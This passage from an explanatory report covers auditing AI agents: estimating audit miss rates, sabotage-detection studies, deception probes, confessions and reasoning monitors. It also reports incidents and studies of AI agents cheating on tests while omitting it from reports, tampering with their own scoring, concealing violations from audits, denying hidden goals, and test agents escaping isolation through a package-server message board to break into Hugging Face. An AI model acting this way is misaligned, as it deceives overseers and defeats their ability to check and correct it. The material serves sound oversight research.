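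Cost depends on how much precision the verifier wants. Using one sensor or tap for every AI chip could require millions of devices, while using one per server rack would be much cheaper but have a larger margin of error. A tap on a link between servers might collect 100 gigabytes a second and fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it would have to save only a sample of the data or hashes of it. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration of their device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

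Cryptographers can already prove that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, which would avoid much of the secrecy problem, but the proofs are so slow that recomputing a sample is far more practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from one model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

Tampering is hardest to rule out when the chips themselves produce the evidence, because the operator controls them and the verifier may distrust their manufacturer. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's relevant security features. Replacing insecure chips would be slow and expensive. Four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

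Separate monitoring devices are easier to secure, since both sides can agree on a simple design and take random samples apart. Cankaya and colleagues also avoid any processor that both sides must trust. Each side supplies some of the components and can check the other's output using passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre.

That doesn't fully solve the problem for recomputation. The numerical checks work best when the verifier uses the same kind of chip as the operator, but those chips could share a hidden flaw. An expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating the chips on trusted hardware might cost around 10,000 times as much. The verifier could instead run the operator's code on a different kind of chip and allow more numerical variation, but it would then miss some small departures from the declaration.

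## How can the actions an audit misses be estimated?

Most of the worked examples so far use an assumed detection probability. In practice, the owner has to estimate it, which is difficult because an audit report lists only the actions the auditor found. One approach is to compare two overlapping records. The owner can also plant actions and count how many the auditor finds, or delete entries from a complete record and see whether the auditor notices.

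### Two overlapping records

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking what share of a later catch has marks. They call this *capture-recapture*, and it works on records too. Suppose that over a busy quarter, the law firm's agent log lists 900 external emails, the mail gateway's log lists 800, and 760 emails appear in both. The agent's log then contains 760 of the gateway's 800 emails, or 95%. If it also contains 95% of all the emails the agent sent, the total is

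$$\hat{N} = \frac{900 \times 800}{760} \approx 947$$

The two logs together list 900 + 800 − 760 = 940 different emails, so about 7 are in neither.

| | In the gateway's log | Not in the gateway's log |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's log | 760 | 140 |
| Not in the agent's log | 40 | About 7 (estimated) |

The standard error of the total is about 3, so even if chance is the only source of error, the number of actions that neither log recorded could be anywhere from about 1 to 13.

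Now suppose the agent also sent 50 emails through a web form that neither log covers. The counts are still 900, 800 and 760, so the estimate is still 947. In fact the agent sent about 997 emails, and 57 of them are in neither log. The standard error is small despite this undercount because its calculation assumes that the two logs miss emails independently.

Statisticians can express the dependence as an odds ratio, $\theta$. This is how many times higher the odds are that the gateway recorded an email if the agent's log also has it. The number in neither log is then

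$$\theta \times \frac{140 \times 40}{760}$$

The estimate is 7 with $\theta = 1$ (independence), 15 with $\theta = 2$, and 37 with $\theta = 5$. The 50 web-form emails correspond to a $\theta$ of about 7.8. All of these values of $\theta$ fit the three known counts equally well, so the owner has to justify one based on how the logs work, or report a range.

Two logs can be dependent even if neither affects the other. Suppose there are 1,000 emails, half of them ordinary messages and half calendar invitations. Each log catches 95% of the ordinary messages but only 50% of the invitations. Each log would then list about 725 emails, with 576 in both, and the formula would put the number in neither at about 38. The true number is about 126. Estimating the two kinds separately would remove the error, but only if the logs show which kind each email is. If neither log records a certain kind of action,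 this method can't estimate that kind separately.

Poor matching causes the opposite error. If faulty identifiers kept 20 of the 760 shared emails from matching, the same calculation would give about 13 emails missing from both logs instead of 7.

The method also fails when both logs are empty for the weekend, which is the case the owner cares about most, because the formula then divides zero by zero. The owner has to take a miss rate from a busier period and use it in the formula for belief after silence. With a miss rate of 7 emails in 947, two empty logs lower the probability that the agent sent an email from 5% to about 0.04%. With a miss rate of 57 in 997, they lower it to 0.3%. Neither figure is reliable for an email that the agent chose to hide.

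### Planted actions

The owner could instead send 60 test emails through the agent, keep a private list of them, and check the log. If all 60 are there, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 5%, because a log that missed 4.9% of such emails would still have a 5% chance of recording all 60.

If the log misses none of the tests, the upper limit on its miss rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 tests without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the log had missed one of the 60 tests, the limit would be about 7.7%.

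The 5% applies only to actions like the planted ones. Suppose the 60 tests covered a mix of actions and the log recorded them all.

| Planted action | Tests | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Email through the gateway | 30 | 9.5% |
| File renamed | 20 | 14% |
| Message through a web form | 10 | 26% |
| File renamed by a script | 0 | No limit |

The owner could still quote 5% for the mixture as a whole, but that figure would mislead anyone asking about web forms. The bottom row is worse, since the tests provide no evidence about scripts.

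If the owner plants all 60 actions on one afternoon, the recorder will be either working or not working for all of them, so they amount to a single test of whether it tends to stop working. Spreading them over several weeks, including nights and weekends, would give a better chance of catching an outage.

A miss rate may also change when the firm switches models. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) analysed 6,743 trials in which an agent broke a rule, for example by recommending a supplier without the required certification. In 4.0% of them, the agent's stated reasoning never mentioned the rule, so an auditor who relied on that reasoning would have missed the violation. The share missed this way ranged from 1.6% for Llama 4 to 7.4% for Mistral Small, even though Mistral Small followed the rules more often overall.

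### Deleted entries

In a deletion test, a tester takes a record known to be complete, removes entries from some copies, and asks an auditor which copies have a gap. The test includes intact copies because an auditor who called every record incomplete would otherwise get a perfect score. If an auditor reports a gap in 70 of 100 altered copies and in 20 of 100 intact copies, the detection probability is 0.7 and the false-alarm rate is 0.2.

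The deletion has to resemble the failure the owner is worried about. Removing a numbered entry leaves a gap in the numbering, so the test may only measure whether the auditor checked the numbers. To imitate an unrecorded event, the altered copy has to look the way the log would have looked if the event had never been recorded.

The score also depends heavily on what the auditor can read besides the record. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, a program with a separate ledger found omissions far more reliably than models that had only the record. A score from one setup would be of little use for predicting the score from the other.

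Auditors should also get separate credit for noticing a gap and for drawing the right conclusion from it. If an auditor spots a missing hour of approvals and declares a breach when Zhao's verdict would be "undecidable", the auditor should get credit only for finding the gap.

A deletion test measures how often the auditor notices a missing record. To estimate how often the recorder misses an action, the owner still needs overlapping records or planted actions.

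### A missing record or a missed reading

Suppose the owner plants 60 emails and the auditor reports 36, a miss rate of 40%. The log may contain all 60, with the auditor having overlooked 24, or it may contain only the 36. The owner can tell which by checking the private list of planted emails against the log as well as the auditor's report. If the auditor overlooked entries, a better reader can go back to the same log, even months later. If the log never had them, the firm needs another recorder, and the evidence from past weekends may be permanently lost.

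Published figures often cover only one of these steps. For instance, METR's estimate of how much of OpenAI's agent traffic was eligible for monitoring does not include how often the monitor missed something in that traffic.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a data protection example that multiplies the probability that an auditor inspects a faulty control by the probability that the auditor then notices the fault. The auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in an inspected control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching a given fault is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 in one audit and $1 - 0.68^3 \approx 0.69$ over three annual audits. Inspecting all 20 controls would raise the 0.32 to 0.80, while noticing every fault in the 8 inspected controls would raise it only to 0.40. Among its recommendations, the book suggests automated checks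 to raise the 0.8.

The 0.69 also depends on the auditor choosing a new random set of 8 controls each year. If the auditor inspected the same 8 every year, the chance would never exceed 0.40, because the auditor would never inspect the other 12.

### Auditors with a detailed record

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested how much auditors overlook when they have a detailed record. The concern is that an AI doing safety research might deliberately sabotage it. Current models can't carry out every kind of research project alone, so a human researcher took the AI's place. The researcher did an honest project on each of ten new questions, then sabotaged nine of them in repeat runs, three of them twice, trying to change the main conclusion. This produced 10 honest and 12 sabotaged projects, each with a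 log of file changes and terminal commands.

Twenty-five auditors with varied experience completed 104 audits, spending up to 90 minutes of active work on each. They knew each project had about an even chance of being sabotaged. They could read the code, results and final report, consult AI assistants and two AI-written audits, and run their own experiments. For each project, they gave a probability of sabotage and five guesses about what was wrong.

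The auditors' probabilities of sabotage barely separated sabotaged projects from honest ones. In a random pair of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, the sabotaged project had a 0.59 chance of getting the higher probability. The 95% interval was 0.37 to 0.77, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. With the alarm threshold at 50%, auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 honest ones. At those rates, an owner who put the chance of sabotage at 5% before the audit would lower it only to about 3.5% after a clean verdict.

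The researcher had planted 33 flaws, 17 of them major enough to distort the main conclusion. The average audit identified about a quarter of the major flaws if partial identifications count as half, or 21% if only full identifications count. For 16 of the 33 flaws, no human auditor made even a partial identification.

More auditors helped, though less than they would have if their misses were independent. Combining the best findings from three audits raised the score for major flaws from 25% to 45%. If each audit had an independent 25% chance of finding each flaw, three would have found about 58%. Some flaws were much harder for every auditor to find, which also biases capture-recapture estimates. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified the same major flaw, and nobody identified the other two. An overlap estimate based on any two of those four auditors would have been one major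 flaw in total, with none missed.

Spreading the available time across several people seems better than giving it all to one. Three separate 30-minute reports together scored 39% on major flaws, compared with 25% for one 90-minute report. Shenoy and colleagues calculated this afterwards from interim reports, so it is not a controlled comparison, and it assumes that somebody could pick out the correct findings.

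The best AI auditors did at least as well as the people, without being able to run experiments.

| Auditor | Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | Major flaws identified, with half credit for partial answers |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI assistance | 0.59 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 44% |

The comparison is less certain than it looks in the table, because the 95% intervals for the differences between these models and people include zero, both for discrimination and for identifying flaws of all kinds. Weaker models did worse than people, with Claude Sonnet 5 identifying only 12% of major flaws. Every person and model completely missed the same five of the 17 major flaws, so an owner could get a clean report from all of them and still have a serious flaw.

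The study doesn't fully isolate missed readings because its log had gaps. The log left out conversations with coding assistants by design, and it kept only the final version of some large files. It also missed some of the researcher's actions because of a few logging failures. Those failures were accidental and unrelated to the sabotage, but they happened in a system built specifically to record research for auditors. The auditors were told not to count gaps between sessions or missing files as sabotage. That instruction was fair because the organisers knew the gaps were innocent, but an ordinary auditor wouldn't know that.

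All the sabotage came from one person, who had already seen the honest results. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to how much a careful reader can overlook, and can't be used as a general miss rate for AI agents.

### What a final score leaves out

Sometimes the evidence is in the log and nobody looks there. Developers often judge agents by a benchmark score, which usually depends only on whether each task ended correctly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers under a written policy.

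Of the 50 tasks, 25 had errors or ambiguities, such as an official answer that contradicted the policy. Excluding those tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model completed correctly in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original scores had made the models look much less capable than they were.

Agents with similar scores could also differ in how often they broke the policy. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pressed for an exception, and Kirgis and colleagues counted how often the agent gave in with an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

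For rare and serious actions, such as deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues recommend a search that minimises misses, since people can easily check a few false alarms by hand. An owner can estimate what the search misses by rereading a random sample of the entries it didn't flag. If it left 10,000 entries unflagged and a careful person finds nothing wrong in 300 of them, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad entries is about 1%, or 100 of the 10,000. The sample can't include actions that never reached the log, so they also require the harness to record every significant part of what the agent did.

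### When the agent responds to the audit

All of these estimates become less reliable if the agent chooses its actions with the audit in mind. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, the researcher rated how easy the sabotage would be to catch after most of the sabotaged projects. No human or AI auditor identified any flaw in the two attacks the researcher expected to be hardest to catch. The auditors were no less suspicious of those projects, although two attacks are far too few to be sure of that. If a saboteur used only such attacks, auditors would miss a much larger share of them than they missed across all twelve projects.

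Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, study a similar problem with the economic model mentioned earlier. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed. An agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and if it chooses the unauthorised one, it also decides how much to conceal. The company providing the agent commits in advance to a random choice of audits and sets the agent's training objective, including the penalty for getting caught. The agent understands the odds of being caught. Concealment lowers those odds, but the concealment itself normally reduces the agent's payoff. Some types of agent gain more from a violation than others.

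In the model, more frequent audits deter some types of agent and lead the rest to conceal more. The *catch rate*, the probability of detecting an agent that still violates, can therefore fall as audits become more frequent.

This could mislead an owner. Suppose 100 agents violate a rule, an audit examines each with probability 10%, and the evidence survives concealment 80% of the time. The catch rate is 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, so the owner detects 8 violations. The owner then doubles the audit probability to 20%. Forty agents stop, and the other 60 hide their violations so well that the evidence survives only 30% of the time.

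| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that violate the rule | 100 | 60 |
| Chance of an audit | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that the evidence survives | 80% | 30% |
| Catch rate | 8% | 6% |
| Violations detected, on average | 8 | 3.6 |

If the owner assumed that evidence still survived 80% of the time, the expected catch rate would be 16%. Dividing 3.6 by 0.16 gives an estimate of about 22 violating agents, when there are 60. The estimate was correct until the change gave the remaining agents a reason to behave differently. The agents that stopped may also have been the easiest to catch, which would lower the catch rate even if nobody concealed more than before.

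Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can still deter every type of agent under three conditions. The evidence has to survive concealment, the agent must be unable to learn before acting whether an audit will happen, and the penalty must be able to exceed the loss of the task's reward. The required audit probability for each channel is the largest value of

$$\frac{\text{net gain from the violation}}{\text{chance that an audit finds surviving evidence} \times \text{penalty}}$$

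If the agent gains 2, an audit has a 50% chance of finding evidence and the penalty is 40, the owner has to audit 10% of the time. If concealment cuts the chance of finding evidence to 5%, the owner has to audit every time. If the agent can erase all the evidence and still gain overall, no audit frequency or penalty is enough. The owner then has to protect the evidence, make concealment harder or reduce the gain, for example by giving the agent credit for stopping.

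A higher penalty can reduce the required number of audits only up to a point. If the agent can spend resources to find out when audits will happen, the audit probability has a minimum that no penalty can lower, because the agent gains most from finding out when audits are rare and penalties are severe.

It is uncertain whether real agents behave like this. Gans and Holden point out that a formal penalty may not change what an agent prefers to do, and that an agent may lose nothing by concealing its actions if it uses the provider's computers. Such an agent might conceal heavily even when audits are rare, so the miss rate could be high from the start.

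More monitoring can also overload the people who review its results. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator and a firm, and finds that partial investment in AI monitoring can lead to congestion instead of deterrence, particularly when people have to review what the AI flags. If a monitor raises 200 flags a week and the firm's reviewers can read only 50, at least 150 will go unread, even if the log contains every relevant action.

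An owner who changes the audit should therefore measure the miss rate again. Sending the same 60 planted emails would show whether the recorder still works, but those emails don't become better hidden when audits become more frequent. In a more useful test, people who know the new rules would try to hide some of the actions, and the owner would count separately how many were recorded and how many were noticed. The result would still cover only the ways of hiding that those people thought of.

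## Can a system's own reports or internal states serve as evidence?

The law firm's owner could ask the agent what it did. If the agent says it emailed a draft contract and names the recipient, the owner can check with that person, and one confirmed email would refute a claim of inaction. But if the agent says it sent nothing, the owner has only the statement of the party being audited. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that an agent has less control over, such as confessions that are rewarded separately, the model's written reasoning, or the numbers the model computes internally as it works.

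### What agents leave out of their final reports

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) measured how often coding agents disclose cheating. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. An agent could pass all five tests only by breaking the specification or by editing the test file, which its instructions forbade. Five of the seven models did one or the other, in a total of 467 runs. Ozer and Nti identified these runs from the code, without relying on the agents' reports.

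Two AI judges from different companies then compared each agent's reasoning with its final report. In 97% of the cheating runs, both judges found that the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification. Only 30% of the reports explained this conflict clearly. Some of the others stated that all the tests passed, which was true, because the agent had rewritten its program to pass them.

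The table applies the formula for silence to each model. It counts a partial disclosure as an admission and assumes that honest agents never admit to cheating.

| Model | Runs with cheating, of 120 | Reports that disclosed it at least partly | Probability of cheating after a report with no admission, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 61% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 60% | 2.0% |
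| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 59% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 14% | 4.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | At most about 0.2% |

A report with no admission of cheating is fairly strong evidence that Kimi K3 did not cheat, but very weak evidence for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Even these assessments are generous, because some partial disclosures mentioned a special case in the code without saying that it broke the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs and reported the faulty test in 238 of them. Ozer and Nti designed the comparison of reasoning and reports after reading the transcripts, and one of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also a subject of the study.

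*BAITBENCH* (2026) found a similar gap in machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. It examined 681 runs with *reward hacking*, where an agent gets a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. In 43% of those runs, the agent identified the shortcut in its own text but presented it as a successful strategy.

Asking the agent beforehand what it would do doesn't seem to work well as a way to set the starting probability $p$. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' direct predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they did, and the predictions understated harmful behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the shortcut in none of Ozer and Nti's 200 hypothetical dilemmas but cheated in 86% of its coding runs.

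### A confession with its own reward

Training usually rewards a model for an answer that looks good, so admitting a shortcut may lower its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to remove this penalty. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a second output, the confession, which must list the instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and mention any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and receive more for admitting that it cheated.

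OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of all test cases. The share of misconduct that went unconfessed is higher, because the model behaved well in some of those cases. It would be 8.8% if half of the cases involved misconduct, and 44% if one in ten did.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research paper, reports combined results from five tests for hallucination (inventing facts). The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%, so it failed to confess about 7% of its hallucinations. It confessed falsely in 11% of cases and correctly reported no hallucination in 42.2%, so about 21% of its answers without hallucinations came with a false confession. (The four shares add up to about 95%.)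 In 11 of the 12 tests in the paper, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved.

If the same rates held for an agent's actions, a confession that mentioned no misconduct would lower the owner's estimated probability of misconduct from 5% to about 0.5%. A confession of misconduct would raise it only to 19%, because false confessions from the many innocent cases would outnumber the true ones. An admission is therefore mainly useful for details, such as an email address and a time, that the owner can check against other records. A match can establish that the action took place.

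The 7% may be too low for an agent with something to hide. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to genuine confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave, but they may not have given it reasons to conceal the misconduct afterwards. They may therefore measure how often the model misunderstands its own conduct, and the owner can learn little from that about how often it would lie.

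*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why they expect training to favour honesty. If a false confession would fool the reward model half the time, honesty earns more as long as the reward model accepts honest confessions more than half the time. It probably will, because a model that cheated can point to exactly what it did. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the answer and the confession. The model learned to fool the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

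This argument is stronger for admissions than for denials. The judge can verify "I cheated on the third test" by looking only at the third test, but to verify "I followed every instruction" it has to search the whole answer for violations, which may be as hard as judging the answer itself. An owner who wants to conclude that nothing happened depends on denials.

In the follow-up by Barak and colleagues, training made the model more likely to admit misconduct that had occurred and had little effect on its answers when none had. The confessions appeared to get worse in one test, which checked for deliberately poor performance. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below a score that would have prevented its deployment. Barak and colleagues also warn that the fixed format may miss problems nobody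 thought to ask about.

The timing of a report also matters, because during a confession the model can still use its internal state from the conversation in question. If the law firm's agent starts a new session on Monday with only the log to read, its answer can't provide evidence beyond what the log contains.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two roles further. It puts the honest reporter in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change how the main model behaves.

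### Written reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer or call a tool. Barak and colleagues point out that usually the only pressure on this text is to help the model with its task, so it can contain things that a final report omits. In the reasoning from Ozer and Nti's cheating runs, the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating 34% of the time, and considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice 35% of the time.

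The reasoning recognised the conflict in 97% of cheating runs, but this is less useful to an auditor than it seems, because an honest agent should recognise the conflict too. The two Claude models nearly always reported it. If honest and cheating agents mention the conflict equally often, finding no mention is not evidence of honesty. Admissions of cheating distinguish them better but are much rarer. Finding no admission would lower the owner's probability only from 5% to 3.3%, although a reader who compared the reasoning with the code would probably do better.

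The owner may also have only part of the reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash return a summary of it, so Ozer and Nti treat their figures for those two models as lower bounds. The provider holds the full text, which could contain an incriminating sentence that the summary omits.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and stresses the need for auditing methods that use more than this reasoning. A miss rate measured on an older model's reasoning may therefore underestimate the rate for Astra.

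### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations from labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and then apply to new text. The model doesn't write the probe's output, and ordinary training doesn't directly reward the model for activations that look innocent.

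Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested whether this makes probes reliable in *Did you lie?*. They count a statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false, so they needed models whose beliefs they knew. They trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief and deny having it. For example, one model treated its user as female. It chose feminine word forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender when asked.

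The probes did well when a prompt told an ordinary model to lie, but much worse on models trained to lie. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest statements it passes, so 0.5 is chance. It fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for one type of probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for another. Cooney and colleagues had set the alarm thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary text. If false alarms stayed at 1%, the first probe would flag only 5% of the trained models' lies, and the absence of an alarm would lower the owner's probability from 5% to 4.8%. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only runs in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

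Cooney and colleagues conclude that probes may help as one audit tool among several, but can't yet support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence. The owner's claim that the agent did nothing is also a claim that something is absent.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report much better results from probes that combine several layers and were trained on more data. They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of them honest and half containing a false statement that a reader could usually identify from the conversation. They then tested the probes on sabotage by agents and denials of a hidden goal, both of which differed from the training data.

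In the sabotage tests, agents had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret second task. After each tool call, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for. They also supplied the answer "No", so the model couldn't avoid the question. The probe estimated how closely the model's activations resembled those for a falsehood, and the researchers subtracted its score for "Yes" from its score for "No".

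The main measure was *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The best probes reached 98.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% on another. The best text monitors limited to the agent's actions reached 97.7% and 97.6%. The probes therefore added little accuracy when the sabotage was visible in the record, although they took far less compute to run.

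Probes have a clearer advantage when the text contains no sign of a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained only one of two models to have a hidden goal, and both models denied having it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader couldn't tell which denial was false. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the honest ones. Mahran's theorem on exact imitation doesn't rule out this kind of detection, because it covers only evaluators who rely on behaviour alone.

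This is the best evidence so far that probes can work on kinds of deception absent from their training. Hollinsworth and colleagues say their probes also work well in the setting where Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective. The result is very recent and comes from the method's developers, so independent replication would help. On the longer set of tasks, a general question caused too many false positives, so the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task. An owner with no particular action in mind may have to accept more false alarms.

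### What a probe may be detecting instead

A probe can score well by learning something that merely accompanies deception in the test. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that its probes detected whether a model was under deceptive instructions, not whether it had carried out the deception. Such a probe could flag an agent that received a harmful instruction and ignored it, so the flag would not distinguish action from inaction. Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage tests partly address this by counting an agent's steps before it began the secret task as negative examples, even though the agent already had the instruction.

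Detectors that read text can make similar mistakes. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector that caught 89% of deliberate underperformance when the honest and deceptive examples came from different models, but 2% when they came from the same model, because it had learned which model wrote the text. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on *sycophantic* lying, which tells users what they want to hear.

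A probe can also have a high AUROC but perform poorly at the threshold an owner would use. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979. The table shows how strongly the absence of an alarm would count as evidence against falsification at two thresholds, if the probe's false-alarm rate for a single turn also applied to a whole run.

| Test | Positive cases flagged | False alarms | Probability after silence, from 5% |
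|---|---|---|---|
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden-goal denials | 94% | 3% | 0.3% |
| *AgentDecept*, looser threshold | 57% | 2% | 2.3% |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | 19% | 1% | 4.1% |

*AgentDecept* ran its agents on Gemini, then replayed their transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's internal state. The probe could therefore use only what was in the transcripts, not the internal state of the agents that acted.

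A probe on the acting model itself requires access to its activations. The law firm rents its model from a provider, so only the provider could run the probe. The firm would have to trust the provider's report that the probe had detected nothing all weekend, or ask an outsider to verify it.

### Training against the detector

The argument that activations are harder to shape than speech depends partly on how developers use the probe. If they penalise a model whenever a probe flags it, the model can reduce the penalty either by no longer misbehaving or by developing activations that let it misbehave without being flagged. The probe would flag nothing in either case. Cooney and colleagues did not train any models against their detectors, but they call doing so an important next step.

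*HACKTRACE* (2026) found that a model's self-report became less informative during training because it increasingly flagged honest work as cheating. The paper compared two penalties for cheating during coding practice, one based on the self-report and the other on a detector trained on the model's behaviour. Late in training, only about 1% of attempts involved cheating under either penalty. But the self-report score for honest, successful attempts averaged 0.30 and later rose to 0.37, while the detector's score stayed at about 0.01. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a model with about a billion weights trained under a lie detector still gave short, deceptive answers that left out sensitive information.

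OpenAI's confessions avoid part of this problem because the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Developers could apply the same idea to probes by keeping at least one out of training and using it only for audits. Even then, if they repeatedly discarded the models that the probe flagged, they would gradually select for models it couldn't read.

### Sensors the system can influence

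An agent may be able to change what a camera or test program shows, even though both are outside the model. In 2021, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, called the resulting problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If somebody steals the diamond but the camera still shows it, the people will see nothing wrong, although the AI's internal picture of the vault may include the theft. The problem is how to get the AI to report that information.

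People can reward only the answers they can check. One AI might report what it knows, and another might report what a person would conclude from the camera. Both give the same answers whenever the camera is right, so training on those cases can't favour the first. Their answers differ only when the camera is wrong, which is when people need the truth.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned this into a testable task in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. *Measurement tampering* means making several measurements indicate success when the real outcome is failure. One of their four datasets consists of short computer programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a simulated vault. Three measurements then check for a diamond by its shine, hardness and name.

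The detector gets 5,000 trusted examples, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, in which they may be wrong. It gets no correct labels for the untrusted examples. All three measurements indicate a diamond in half of the untrusted examples, but the diamond is missing from one in five of those. The detector has to use what the underlying model has learned about the programs to tell which of these examples actually contain a diamond.

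Another dataset, which is closer to an audit, contains stories in which an AI must reach a profit target and an auditor checks the bank's website, telephones the bank and examines the transactions. In some stories, the AI interferes with these checks instead of making the money. Roger and colleagues' methods beat simple alternatives on most of the four datasets but fell short of the best possible performance. The researchers also built the examples themselves, so no AI had tampered with a real measurement.

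In their hidden-goal tests, which have much the same structure, Hollinsworth and colleagues train a probe mainly on falsehoods that people can check and test it on ones they can't check from the text. The probe's success suggests that probes can read some knowledge a model doesn't report. But researchers can score such tests only if they already know what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because establishing the belief is itself a form of lie detection. Such tests can include only beliefs that some method can reveal, so they may make probes look more reliable than they would be on beliefs that no other method could find.

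There is a simpler solution when an outsider can measure the outcome again. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks and let them edit the files in their workspace, including the program that calculated their score. The researchers compared the score each agent reported with one they calculated themselves. With locked scoring, they used a clean copy of the program that the agent couldn't edit.

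The agents tried to change the scoring in about half of the runs without being told to cheat. The clean copy made every such attempt ineffective but increased the median running time by 25% to 31%. The study used two small, old models, and the figure of about half combines results from two agent designs, so most of the attempts may have come from one of them.

A mismatch between the two scores did not prove tampering. Atinafu and Cohen also ran a control agent that changed nothing, and its scores still differed in 11 of 240 runs with an editable scoring program. They label a mismatch inconclusive unless there is also evidence of tampering, such as a change to the scoring program.

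Atinafu and Cohen looked for a second kind of cheating, in which an agent reads the test answers while training its model. Their file log recorded no attempt by any agent that was free to choose its own edits. However, the log can miss files read by other programs that the agent's code starts, so they suggest recording at the operating-system level.

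## What did investigators recover after the 2026 incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents left far more evidence than the law firm's agent would, but investigators still couldn't establish everything the agents had done.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit particular software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another and the internet. Some of the test's tasks were probably impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

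### Alerts that did not stop the agents

OpenAI staff noticed some of the agents' activity before the break-in. Around 26 May, 46 days before agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and some unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop.

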